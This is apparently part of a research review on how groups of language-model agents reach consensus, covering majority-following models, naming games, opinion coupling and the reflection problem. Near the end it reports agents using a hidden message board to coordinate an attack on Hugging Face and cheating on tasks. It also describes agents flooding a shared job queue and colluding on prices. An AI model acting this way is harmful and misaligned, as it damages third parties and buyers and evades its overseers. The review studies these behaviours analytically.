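The main evidence comes from *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2025), first released in 2024 under another title. Each group started with half its agents supporting k and half supporting z, two meaningless letters. At each step, the researchers picked one agent at random, showed it a list of its "friends" (all the other agents, under random names) with the option each one supported, and asked which option it wanted to support. The prompt gave no reason to agree. The agents had no memory and the list left out the agent's own current option, so a reply could depend only on what the others had chosen. In a group of N agents, N of these steps make one round.

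Let m be the share of agents on the first option minus the share on the second. It is 0 for an even split and 1 or −1 for unanimity. The chance that an agent picked the first option was close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The majority force β sets how steep the curve is. (It has nothing to do with the exponent β in the Cucker-Smale weight.) If β is 0, the agent is tossing a coin, and if β is very large, it always joins the majority. Suppose that 60% of the others support the first option, so that m is 0.2. An agent with a β of 1 picks that option about 60% of the time, and an agent with a β of 3 picks it about 77% of the time.

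De Marzo and colleagues tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. The formula fitted all except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which leaned slightly against small majorities. Physicists use the same formula for the Curie-Weiss model of a magnet. Heat flips a magnet's atoms at random, so a strong majority force corresponds to a low temperature.

### Two thresholds

If we count the options as 1 and −1, an agent that responds to a lead of m makes an average choice of tanh(βm). Each round therefore moves the group's lead towards tanh(βm), which is roughly βm when the lead is small. So a small lead shrinks if β is below 1 and grows if β is above 1. If a group starts evenly split, chance soon puts one option slightly ahead, and conformity then enlarges that lead if β is above 1.

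The lead stops growing when m = tanh(βm). For β = 1.5, this happens when m is about 0.86, with 93% of the agents on one option and 7% on the other. This partial agreement differs from the lasting camps that bounded confidence produces, because any agent may join the minority at one update and leave it at the next.

Unanimity takes a stronger majority force. Even if everyone else agrees, an agent still picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β). A group of N agents that is close to unanimous will therefore have about Ne^(−2β) dissenters at any time, and this number falls below one when

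β > (ln N)/2

De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold from the size of the random fluctuations. The threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. The time a group needs to agree grows only with the logarithm of its size above the threshold, but exponentially with its size well below it.

This second threshold is gradual. With β = 1.5, a group of 50 typically has three or four dissenters at any moment, so all 50 will occasionally happen to agree. A group of 1,000 has about 70 dissenters and will essentially never be unanimous. Both groups have the same 93% majority, which would be enough agreement for many purposes.

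In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agents reached unanimity within ten rounds in all 20 runs. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo agents never did. Llama 3 70B agents were clearly moving toward agreement but hadn't reached it when the runs ended.

### Does conformity weaken in larger groups?

De Marzo and colleagues found that for most of their models, β fell once groups became large enough. They call the size at which the falling β meets the rising threshold the critical group size. If β stayed the same in groups of every size, the rising threshold would rarely matter, because a β of 5 would be enough for about 22,000 agents to agree.

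*AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, the version published in 2026, keeps this conclusion. According to ScienceAlert, it covers ten models and puts the limit on group size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still agreed in groups of 1,000, the largest size tested. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are now mostly of historical interest. The GPT-4 Turbo figure was also uncertain at the time because the preprint timed only one run with 1,000 agents.

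Among these models, the critical size grew roughly exponentially with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. If that trend continued, the critical size for current models would be too large to matter in practice.

It isn't clear why β fell. A narrow majority may be harder to detect in a long list. De Marzo and colleagues found no major drop in performance on simple counting tasks as lists grew longer, but a model that counts correctly when asked to might not count at all when the prompt asks only for a choice. If so, giving agents the totals instead of the full list should raise the limit.

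In the preprint's most striking picture, the researchers split 150 Llama 3 70B agents into smaller and smaller groups until each group agreed. One group of 25 agents agreed quickly. The researchers gave each group ten rounds and, if any disagreement remained, divided it by opinion and ran the parts separately. This rule would have split even a group with a stable 93% majority.

### When the model favours one option

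The choice of meaningless letters mattered a lot because the models strongly preferred "yes" when the options were "yes" and "no". Letters produced only mild preferences, which De Marzo and colleagues cancelled out by randomly swapping the two letters during the run. Their experiment therefore excluded the model's own leanings by design.

A follow-up study by De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, brings those leanings back in. It covers nine models and 100 pairs of opposing positions on real topics, and adds a bias h to the formula:

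P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

An agent with a bias of h = 0.2 towards the first option responds as if that option's lead were 0.2 larger than it is. When β = 2 and every agent has this bias, a group that starts evenly split ends up with about 99% of its agents on the first option. But if more than about 72% start on the other option, conformity outweighs the bias, and the group typically settles with about 94% on that other option.

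With a threshold, the starting opinions can decide the outcome, whereas in averaging with a prior pull they fade and the group always ends up at the favoured answer. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues use this to explain how groups can get stuck in positions that their members would individually reject. If the bias is strong enough, the group still reaches the favoured answer from any start. At β = 2, this takes a bias of about 0.27.

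A group with two stable outcomes also responds to pressure differently from an averaging group. If outside influence pushes it past the tipping point, it stays on the new option after the influence ends, and an equal push back may not reverse the change. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, found this effect in a separate experiment, where consensus was far harder to remove than to establish.

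They also measured how likely an agent is to adopt a claim as more of its peers endorse it, and again found an S-shaped curve. The number of endorsements needed depended on the claim's plausibility, its source's reliability and the agent's disposition. Beliefs spread further on clustered networks, where an agent's neighbours tend to be neighbours of one another, than on random ones. That makes sense if one endorsement is rarely enough, because an agent in a cluster is more likely to hear the same claim from several neighbours.

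### The naming game

Every agent saw the whole group in the experiments with k and z, but in the naming game, which Passaro and colleagues also used, agents meet in pairs and never see the group. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran the game with groups of 24 agents. At each meeting, two random agents each picked a letter from a list of ten without knowing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt contained a record of its last five meetings and an instruction to maximise its own points, but no mention that the agent belonged to a group.

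Every group came to agree on one letter. This took at most about 15 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, and longer with the older Llama 2 70B. Groups of 200 agents took about as many rounds to agree.

When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, groups always settled on the letter A, because individual agents strongly preferred it from the start. But some groups favoured particular letters even though their members had no such preference. This is collective bias, a group's tendency to settle on one option more often than you would expect from its members' individual preferences.

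Ashery and colleagues traced how a bias arose in Llama 3.1 agents that chose between two letters, Q and M. In their first meeting, the agents picked M 51% of the time, which is consistent with no preference. After a match, they almost always repeated the letter, and after a mismatch they almost always switched. The bias appeared in the third meeting, when agents that had played M and then Q without matching either time picked M 85% of the time. Agents that had played Q and then M without a match picked Q only 45% of the time.

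Over all the likely histories, M made up 56% of third choices. An agent that plays M is therefore slightly more likely to match, and a match makes it repeat M, so M's lead grows. Unlike the prior pull in Dhayalkar's tests, this leaning appears only after particular experiences, so asking a fresh agent which letter it prefers would not reveal it.

Groups could also abandon a letter they had agreed on. Ashery and colleagues added committed agents that always played the other letter and measured how many it took to convert the rest. The share needed ranged from 2% of the group for Llama 3 70B (one agent out of 48) to 67% for Llama 2 70B. Replacing the letter that groups tended to favour took more committed agents than replacing the other one. Llama 3.1 groups that began in agreement on Q drifted to M without any committed agents.

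### Why larger groups are more predictable

Flint et al. used the naming game to study what changes as a group grows. They replaced the letters with 11 pairs of socially loaded words, such as "man" and "woman", and used four models: Phi-4, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 70B. An agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five meetings can have only 1,365 different memories. For each memory, they recorded the probability that the model would pick each word. Looking up these probabilities let them simulate very large groups, and the results closely matched smaller runs with the language models.

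In groups of 24, interaction amplified individual agents' preference for "Mexican" over "American", created a preference for "African" over "White" among agents that had none, and reversed a preference for "straight" over "gay", so that groups usually agreed on "gay". The word a group agreed on also depended on the model. Single agents of all four models had nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", but Phi-4 and QwQ-32B groups settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his".

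The same word won more reliably in larger groups. GPT-4o groups chose "African" over "White" in 60% of runs with 3 agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and essentially all runs with 1,000. The outcome became certain at 2 agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", but only at about 10,000 for QwQ-32B with "Black" and "White".

To explain this, Flint et al. describe an infinitely large group, in which luck averages out. Let xₖ be the share of agents whose memory is in state k. Then

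dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j)

The first term is the rate at which agents leave state k, since each meeting changes an agent's memory. The second is the rate at which agents enter it. Agents in state i meet agents in state j at a rate of xᵢxⱼ, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that such a meeting puts the first agent into state k. The equation is called mean-field because each agent in effect responds to the average state of the group.

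The shares stop changing when every agent remembers only the same word, so each word has one such resting point. A resting point is stable if the group returns to it after a small disturbance. For most combinations of model and word pair, one or both resting points are stable. If both are stable, each has a basin of attraction, which is the set of starting conditions that lead to it. All the agents start with empty memories, so an infinitely large group always starts in the same basin and ends with the same word.

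In a small group, early luck can push the agents into the other basin. As a simplified example, suppose each agent first picks the stronger word with 50% probability, and the word wins whenever at least 45% of the agents pick it. A group of 10 falls short of 45% in about 38% of runs, a group of 100 in about 14%, and a group of 1,000 in less than 0.1%.

In a very small group, the outcome reflects the agents' first choices, because whichever word gets an early lead tends to win. In a large group, it reflects how agents respond to a history of matches and mismatches. This difference explains how Llama could switch from "straight" to "gay" only in groups of six or more. A test with two or three agents would have pointed to the wrong word for those larger groups.

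Llama groups converged less often on "old" or "young", and on "less" or "more", as they grew. The equation explains the result for "less" and "more". Neither resting point is stable, so whenever the group gets close to agreeing on one word, its members' responses push it away again.

### Why size hinders agreement in one experiment and not in the other

De Marzo et al. found that large groups fail to agree, while Flint et al. found that nearly all of theirs agree, and more predictably. These findings mostly don't conflict, partly because the studies measured different things. De Marzo et al. tested whether a group agrees at all, and they swapped names, which left no favoured option for a large group to become certain about. Flint et al.'s naming game result concerns which word wins when the group does agree.

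The agents also had different information and incentives. In the first experiment, each agent read a list that grew with the group, and it gained nothing by matching anyone. A naming-game agent considers five meetings, whether the group has 24 members or 10,000, and it earns points for matching. As a result, its choices vary very little once a word is established. After two matches on M, for example, a Llama 3.1 agent picked M again 99.9% of the time. De Marzo told PsyPost that adding goals or rewards should make coordination easier.

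The standards for agreement also differed. De Marzo and colleagues required every agent to be on the same option, while Flint et al. counted a group as agreed once 98% of its recent meetings were matches. If agents with a β of 2.4 met in random pairs, just under 1% of them would be dissenting at any time. About 98.2% of meetings would then be matches, so a large group of any size would meet the 98% standard. The same agents would start to fail the unanimity standard in groups of more than about 120.

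Flint et al. attribute the difference to whether agents see the whole group. That seems likely to explain much of it, but neither study varied the information, the rewards and the standard separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

### Agreeing too early

Randomness can help a group search for a good answer, because some members need to keep exploring. In particle swarm optimisation, simulated particles move through a space of possible solutions, each drawn towards the best points that it and its neighbours have found. In *Unraveling the emergence of collective behavior in networks of cognitive agents*, Zomer and De Domenico (2026) replaced the particles with language-model agents. Individually, the agents made better decisions than particles, but they tended towards consensus and quickly exploited any pattern they noticed, which made the swarm prone to settle before finding the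 best solution.

A strong majority force would be useful for picking a file format but could be harmful in a search, where the first popular answer may be a poor one. Changing the network could reduce this problem, but convergence would usually be slower than in ordinary particle swarms.

### How this differs from the Cucker-Smale model

The Cucker-Smale model has no noise, and its birds can agree on any velocity. A flock settles on its mean starting velocity, so a slightly different start leads to a slightly different outcome. When agents choose between two options instead, a small difference at the start can reverse which one they agree on.

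Both theories have thresholds, but for different reasons. Birds fail to flock if they separate faster than their influence can align them. Agents that always see the whole group can't separate in this way, but they fail to agree if they respond too weakly or too randomly to what they see. Adding agents also raises the majority force needed for unanimity, whereas in Choi and colleagues' version of the flocking theorem, adding birds within the same range of positions and velocities doesn't make flocking any less certain.

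The two theories therefore make conflicting predictions about the experiment with k and z. Every agent in that experiment saw every other agent's choice at every step. This is the most favourable network for averaging, but the Claude 3 Haiku groups never agreed.

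## Do agents always move towards their neighbours?

The averaging view requires every agent to move towards what it reads. Dhayalkar's negative realised weights suggest that some agents move away instead, and strong enough repulsion can keep a group apart permanently. Yang examined both this repulsion and whether a quick test on two agents can predict what a larger group will do, using five models from mid-2026: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

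### Changing what one neighbour says

In Yang's basic test, an agent with an opinion between 0 and 100 reads one neighbour's opinion and updates its own. Yang repeats this with different neighbour opinions, keeps everything else the same, and fits a straight line to the agent's answers. The slope is the coupling. If raising the neighbour's opinion by 40 points raises the agent's answer by 10, the coupling is 0.25. An agent that ignores its neighbour has a coupling of 0, one that copies it has a coupling of 1, and one that moves away has a negative coupling.

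The coupling ranged from 0.15 for Claude to 0.43 for DeepSeek, and rewording the prompt made little difference. Whether the number came from a neighbour also made little difference. DeepSeek's coupling was 0.47 when it did and 0.50 when Yang presented the number as an impersonal figure, while Claude's was 0.11 and 0.09 respectively. The test therefore seems to measure how a model responds to evidence in general, not anything specifically social.

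Yang also gave each agent a strong opinion and a hostile neighbour. Agents from all five models either moved towards the neighbour or stayed where they were.

The next groups had two communities, one starting low on the scale and the other high. By default, the gap between the communities shrank to between 38% and 55% of its original size, depending on the model. When the agents were told to show confirmation bias, the gap ended at 102% to 109% of its original size. Those communities barely moved, which is much milder than the runaway separation that repulsion can cause.

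### A test for prior pull

To detect pull towards the model's prior, Yang starts groups at different average opinions and plots each group's final average against its initial one. If the agents only average opinions, the initial differences between groups persist in full and the slope is 1. If only the model's prior determines the outcome, all groups finish at the same average and the slope is 0.

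Values in between have a meaning too. Yang adds prior pull to the Friedkin-Johnsen model:

x(t+1) = γWx(t) + (1 − γ − q)x(0) + qp

Here γ is the coupling, p is the favoured opinion and q is the strength of the pull towards it. If the weights in W preserve the group's mean, the final mean m\* must satisfy m\* = γm\* + (1 − γ − q)m(0) + qp. Solving for m\* gives

m\* = (1 − κ)m(0) + κp, where κ = q/(1 − γ)

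so the slope is 1 − κ. With γ = 0.4 and q = 0.3, for example, κ is 0.5. If the favoured opinion is 50, groups that start at 20 and 80 finish at 35 and 65.

A slope of 1 doesn't quite establish averaging, because a drift that added 10 points to every group would leave the slope unchanged. Yang therefore also checks how far the groups shift on average.

On remote work, social media and nuclear power, groups from all four models in this test had slopes near 1 and shifted by about a point at most. The models differed more on settled facts. Claude and GPT-5.5 groups dropped by 46 points on the claim that the Earth is flat and by 27 or 28 on the claim that vaccines are harmful. DeepSeek groups dropped by 18 and 6.5 points, and Gemini groups barely moved on either claim. The Gemini agents did almost nothing but average their opinions, so a group of them that starts out convinced the Earth is flat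 will stay convinced.

In Yang's groups, a bias towards accurate information appeared only on settled facts and only in some models. Yang therefore qualifies an earlier conclusion by Yun-Shiuan Chuang and colleagues, who attributed consensus among language-model agents to an inherent bias of this kind.

The flat-Earth result could also come from the limits of the scale. The favoured answer is close to 0, the bottom of the scale, so groups with any downward tendency would end up there and flatten the slope. To rule this out, Yang used facts whose answers lie inside the scale, namely the percentage of water on Earth's surface (71), water in the human body (60) and oxygen in the air (21). Qwen groups rose to 71 when they started at 15 and fell to 71 when they started at 90, which a boundary at 0 can't explain. Their slopes were about 0 on all three facts. Claude and GPT-5.5 had slopes of 0.10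 or less on two of the facts but 0.72 on water in the body. Gemini stayed close to averaging on all three, and so did DeepSeek except on oxygen, where its slope was 0.34.

The test is worse at detecting a weak pull in a short run. Yang found that Claude and GPT-5.5 agents were attached to their latest opinion and hardly at all to their first one. The starting opinions then keep losing influence, so the slope depends on how long the group talks. With a pull of 1% per round, the slope is 0.96 after four rounds, which looks like averaging, but 0.45 after 80 rounds.

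### Why a pair may not predict a group

When Yang had the neighbour send a written argument instead of a number, GPT-5.5's coupling rose from 0.18 to 0.35, while DeepSeek's fell from 0.43 to 0.27. Using numbers from five neighbours instead of one raised Claude's coupling from 0.15 to 0.42 and GPT-5.5's from 0.18 to 0.67.

Yang then measured each model's group pull, which is how far an agent shifts after reading free text from a group whose views differ from its own. Finally, groups of six agents held free-text discussions in which each agent read all the others' messages.

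| Model | Pairwise coupling | Group pull | Final spread of opinions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.25 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.28 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.43 | about 0.01 | 59 to 76 |

The two models with the lowest pairwise coupling converged, while the model with the highest did not. Agents running those two models also ended up closest together in groups of ten, on sparser networks and from uneven starting opinions. On the sparsest ring, though, even their groups had a spread of about 35 points.

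These discussions limit what we can conclude from the two-community runs. With three of the five models, the agents stayed far apart without any instruction to show confirmation bias. Hardly any of them moved, so repulsion isn't needed to explain the separation.

Group pull predicted the final spread much better. Across 16 models, including 11 open ones, the correlation between the two was −0.70, so groups with a stronger pull usually ended closer together. Mixtral 8x22B was an exception, with a high group pull but no convergence. The correlation isn't very surprising, since measuring group pull is close to running the first round of the discussion.

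The reversal between pairs and groups conflicts with additive models, in which an agent sums or averages its neighbours' influence. If it averages, five neighbours who agree count exactly as much as one. If it sums, they count for at least as much as one, unless the response levels off. DeepSeek came close to responding to one neighbour and ignoring five who agreed, which should not happen in either case.

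The evidence for a general reversal is weak. Across the 15 models with both measurements, the rank correlation between pairwise coupling and group pull was −0.48 (p = 0.07), so chance could plausibly have produced it. The pairwise figures also came from numbers and the group figures from free text, so the comparison changed the type of data as well as the number of neighbours. Yang's claim that additivity rules out any negative correlation across models is also too strong. One model could have a coupling of 0.1 with one neighbour and 0.5 with five, while another stays at 0.4 because it gives the extra neighbours no weight. Both are additive, but the model with the stronger pairwise coupling has the weaker group pull.

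A cleaner test is to change only one neighbour. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) had seven peers give a wrong answer, then switched one of them to the right answer. In an additive model, this can only weaken the pull towards the wrong answer. Yet five of the 12 LLMs tested adopted the majority's wrong answer more often. The largest rise was 9.6 percentage points, in Qwen2.5 7B. The rises and falls cancelled out across the 12 LLMs, so this is evidence about particular LLMs.

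The number of neighbours can matter in other ways. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that ten peers often had no more influence than five on the models it covered, and that an answer far from the model's own had almost no influence. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) examined correct answers that 23 models had kept when one peer contradicted them. When four peers did so, the models abandoned 14.7% of those answers on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA, a harder science exam. An additive model with a threshold could explain this, but a test with only one peer would not have revealed it.

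Tests on single agents can still predict how a group behaves if each agent sees what it would see in the group. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) had Mistral 7B agents decide whether to share a political post after reading how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. Agents shared a post at most 1% of the time when 2 out of 10 accounts had shared it, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 out of 100 had. A model that uses only the proportion of accounts would wrongly predict the same rate in both cases.

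Baumann and Starnini therefore measured f(m, k), the probability of sharing when m of an agent's k contacts have shared. An agent gets another chance each time one more contact shares, so the probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have is

1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)]

This predicted how far posts spread among 1,000 agents, including how many initial sharers a post needed to spread widely. Predictions failed when they averaged over agents with different numbers of contacts or used only the response measured in one large group.

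These agents had no memory and made a yes-or-no choice from two numbers, so they were unusually easy to predict. When agents hold opinions over many rounds, small prediction errors can build up. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) reanalysed 9,455 runs with 32 agents each and found that knowing the neighbours' opinions always improved predictions of an agent's next opinion, but improved forecasts of the whole group less consistently. In a later test with Qwen agents, a simple two-state model fitted to the first three rounds beat a more detailed model of who influences whom. Running a real group for a few rounds may therefore be a better use of a testing budget than measuring pairs more precisely.

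### Repulsion or drift?

Yang found no repulsion from a hostile neighbour in five frontier models. In Dhayalkar's eight small open models, between 5% and 24% of updates had a negative realised weight, meaning movement away from neighbours. The difference could come from model size, the task, or drift that would have happened without any neighbour.

Model size alone is the least convincing explanation. Dhayalkar's largest model, Gemma 2 9B, had the most negative weights, and Mistral 7B had the fewest. Yang's 11 open models included two of Dhayalkar's, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and all the pairwise couplings in that set were positive, between 0.25 and 0.34. The only negative figure Yang reports, a group pull of −0.10 for the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, could be noise. Size did matter in the experiment with one dissenting peer, where all five models that conformed more had 3 to 14 billion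 parameters and all four with at least 27 billion conformed less.

Large models can also move away from a suggestion. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, added short cues to moral questions, such as a sentence about what people preferred in a recent survey. They compared the answers with those given to the same questions without a cue, so ordinary drift can't explain the effects. On two of the three tests, about three-quarters of the significant effects on GPT-5.2 without reasoning went against the cue, while DeepSeek V3.2 almost never moved against it.

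The task made a large difference in that study. Across all models, 17.7% of significant effects went against the cue when the question was which group of people to save from death, compared with 10.5% on a test of social stereotypes and 0.2% on everyday dilemmas. The cues came from the prompt rather than from other agents, so this doesn't establish that agents repel one another. But it makes the task a plausible reason for the disagreement, since Yang's hostile-neighbour test asked for opinions, whereas Dhayalkar asked for calibrated probabilities, mostly on claims with a known answer.

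Drift probably accounts for many of the negative weights, since it can outweigh a real attraction to the neighbour. If an agent at x would shift by d just by reconsidering, and also moves a share c of the way towards its neighbour at xⱼ, the realised weight is c + d/(xⱼ − x). Drift doesn't affect Yang's slope, because it is the same whatever the neighbour says and so cancels out.

Dhayalkar corrected for drift when counting updates that left the visible range, but not when counting negative weights. The published figures still allow a rough check, since every update with a negative weight also leaves the range. For Gemma 2 9B, about 1,220 updates had a negative weight, but only about 430 updates in total left the range against the model's drift. So at least 64% of the updates with a negative weight went in the direction of the drift. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share is more than half. The check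 uses only the direction of each update, so some of these agents may have moved further than drift alone would take them. For Qwen2.5 7B, about 1,080 updates had a negative weight and about 1,120 left the range against the drift, so the check can't show whether drift explains any of the negative weights.

Fitted models also suggest that agents can move outside the range of their starting opinions without repelling each other. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* uses a rule in which each agent is attracted to its neighbour and to a hidden favoured answer, with no repulsion. The pull towards the hidden answer was about equally strong in all three language models, but in Llama 3.1 70B that answer usually lay well outside the starting range, so opinions moved out of the range towards it.

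In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) used five-round debates between two agents to estimate the other agent's influence separately from the model's own leaning. The average influence was attractive in all six models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, though only barely in Grok 4.1 Fast. But their fit also has a term for how the second speaker responds to the first speaker's opening opinion, and this was repulsive in five models. In Llama's first round it outweighed the attraction. This term predicted very little by itself, but the results don't rule out repulsion in particular exchanges.

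Dhayalkar's existing data could settle part of the dispute. Yang's slope could be fitted across the seven neighbour credences for each combination of claim, starting credence and wording. This would give 1,260 slopes per model, and a clearly negative slope would indicate repulsion regardless of drift. Another check is how the frequency of negative weights changes as the neighbour's credence gets further from the agent's own. It should fall if drift is responsible and rise if agents are averse to distant opinions.

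A new experiment could then separate the effects of model size and task. Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and several frontier models would all answer both Yang's opinion questions and Dhayalkar's factual claims, with zero, one and five neighbours. Closed models often don't provide token probabilities, so the experiment could use repeated sampling instead. Negative slopes would suggest an effect of size if they appeared only in the small models, or of the task if they appeared in small and large models on the same questions. If no slopes were negative, drift would be the best explanation for Dhayalkar's result.

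## Do agents become alike through interaction, or were they alike from the start?

Agents may respond to one another in a test and still agree for reasons other than mutual influence. Copies of one model may act alike before they exchange any messages, in which case there is no convergence for consensus theory to explain.

Suppose two copies of a model each choose between options A and B without any contact, and they make the same choice 80% of the time. (This would happen if each copy picked A about 89% of the time.) In new runs, the copies discuss the options first and again match 80% of the time. This agreement is no evidence of influence, because the copies matched just as often without discussion. An observer who expected unrelated agents to match half the time might wrongly credit the discussion with 30 percentage points of agreement.

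It doesn't rule out influence either. If each copy switched to the other's first answer, the pairs that disagreed would swap answers and still disagree. Agreement would stay at 80%, even though each copy's final answer depended entirely on the other's first answer.

### The reflection problem

Social scientists have the same difficulty with people. Members of a group may behave alike because each responds to what the others do, or because they have similar characteristics and face similar circumstances. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, calls the difficulty of telling these explanations apart the reflection problem. He compares it to watching a person and their mirror image move almost simultaneously. Without some knowledge of optics, an observer couldn't tell whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or something else moves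 both.

The mathematics comes from Manski's *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1991). A simplified version for copies of one model is

y = gm + c

Here y is the chance that a copy picks option A, m is the share of the group that picks it, g is the strength of the group's influence, and c is what the model and its instructions contribute. If every copy has the same c, then y and m are equal on average, so

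m = c / (1 − g)

If 80% of the copies pick A, g could be 0 and c could be 0.8, which would mean no influence. But g = 0.5 and c = 0.4 fit equally well, and so do g = 0.75 and c = 0.2. Watching more copies for longer wouldn't show which pair is right, because all these pairs predict 80%. Adding groups that run other models wouldn't help either, because each model has its own unknown c.

The order in which people act generally doesn't show whether one influenced the other or they were already alike, even though influence has to run from an earlier action to a later one. Shalizi and Thomas (2010) prove this in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* for cases where people who share a hidden trait are more likely to be connected. They imagine two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Ian may have copied Joey. But they may also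 have become friends through a shared fondness for roller coasters, and the same taste for thrills could have led each of them to jump. Or they may both have been on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940, when it was collapsing and jumping was safer than staying.

Restraining Joey would tend to stop Ian from jumping off the bridge only if Ian was copying him. In the roller-coaster case, Joey's jump still predicts Ian's because it is evidence of a trait that Joey's friends are likely to share. The prediction therefore doesn't show that Ian copied Joey, even after adjusting for Ian's past behavior.

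AI agents on an open site can choose what to respond to, so the same problem arises there. An agent that replies to posts about religion may have had instructions about religion from the start. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) looked for influence on Moltbook by checking whether agents' later posts moved towards posts they had commented on. The later posts were just as likely to move away, and the changes looked like those in a random baseline. Any remaining similarity probably came from shared circumstances, such as two agents posting about the same breaking news. But the test covered only posts that agents commented on, so it could have missed the influence of posts they merely read.

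A recent security incident is harder to interpret. OpenAI agents used a hidden message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and at least one reasoned that it should continue because its peers were. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already exploring ways to cheat on its task. The board may therefore have brought together agents already inclined to misbehave, just as a thrill-seekers' club would have brought together Ian and Joey.

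### Anthropic's experiments

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several groups of agents that acted alike, sometimes with bad results. Shared origin seems to explain some of these cases, while others depend more on incentives or on what the agents could see of one another.

In one experiment, 30 agents built on the same model came online at the same time to create a game. Eighteen of them each started a branch, a separate line of work on the shared code, named "mvp-game-loop". Their shared origin is the best explanation for the matching names, because the simultaneous start left little time for copying, and an agent that saw the name in use would have had a reason to pick another.

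A writing workshop where agents had no guidance on subject matter gives even stronger evidence that they were alike from the start. Several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Messages within one run can't explain why the same title appeared in another.

Anthropic also asked a group of agents to each build something impressive. Over half built ray tracers, which draw images by simulating light, or compilers that can compile their own code. These agents could communicate, so some may have copied the idea from another agent. Comparing them with the same number of isolated agents would show how many would have chosen those projects anyway.

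Incentives explain more of what happened when agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. An agent that made requests less often would presumably have lost its place to the others, so even agents with very different origins would have had a reason to flood the queue. The agents affected one another through congestion rather than by moving towards a neighbour's opinion. Shared origin may still explain why they all responded to the congestion with the same tactic.

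The agents also played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting in any single round but everyone does better if all cooperate. They could talk to one another, settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. The incentive explains why they would defect, but not why they did so simultaneously. Retaliation does not explain the timing either, because it would have come a round later. The timing therefore suggests either that every copy reasoned the same way or that they coordinated through their messages. Repeating the game with messages blocked would help to distinguish these explanations.

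In a pricing game, three to eight agents bought goods at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit from selling them. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They reached this agreement through interaction, although the prospect of higher profits gave them a reason to agree. When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents still matched prices to the penny.

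But the sellers could still see one another's prices on a public listings board, so removing the private channel didn't isolate them. Sellers with the same costs and the same model might also arrive at the same price independently. To separate these causes, an experimenter could hide the board in some runs and alter one seller's listed price in others. If the other sellers followed the altered price, that would show influence.

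Anthropic describes individual agents as "low variance" and expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents will have different contexts and won't all run Claude. How much variety other models would add depends on how different they really are.

### How similar different models' answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked more than 70 models 100 open-ended questions, such as requests for a metaphor or a slogan, and collected 50 answers to each question from each model. They measured the similarity between the answers' embeddings, with 1 meaning identical. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same question was above 0.8. The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, so changing the model added little variety.

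These scores make the answers look more alike than they are. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity between answers to unrelated questions, which was only 0.1 to 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead used pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same question, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. Both metaphors are short, on the same topic and in the same language. Such pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8.

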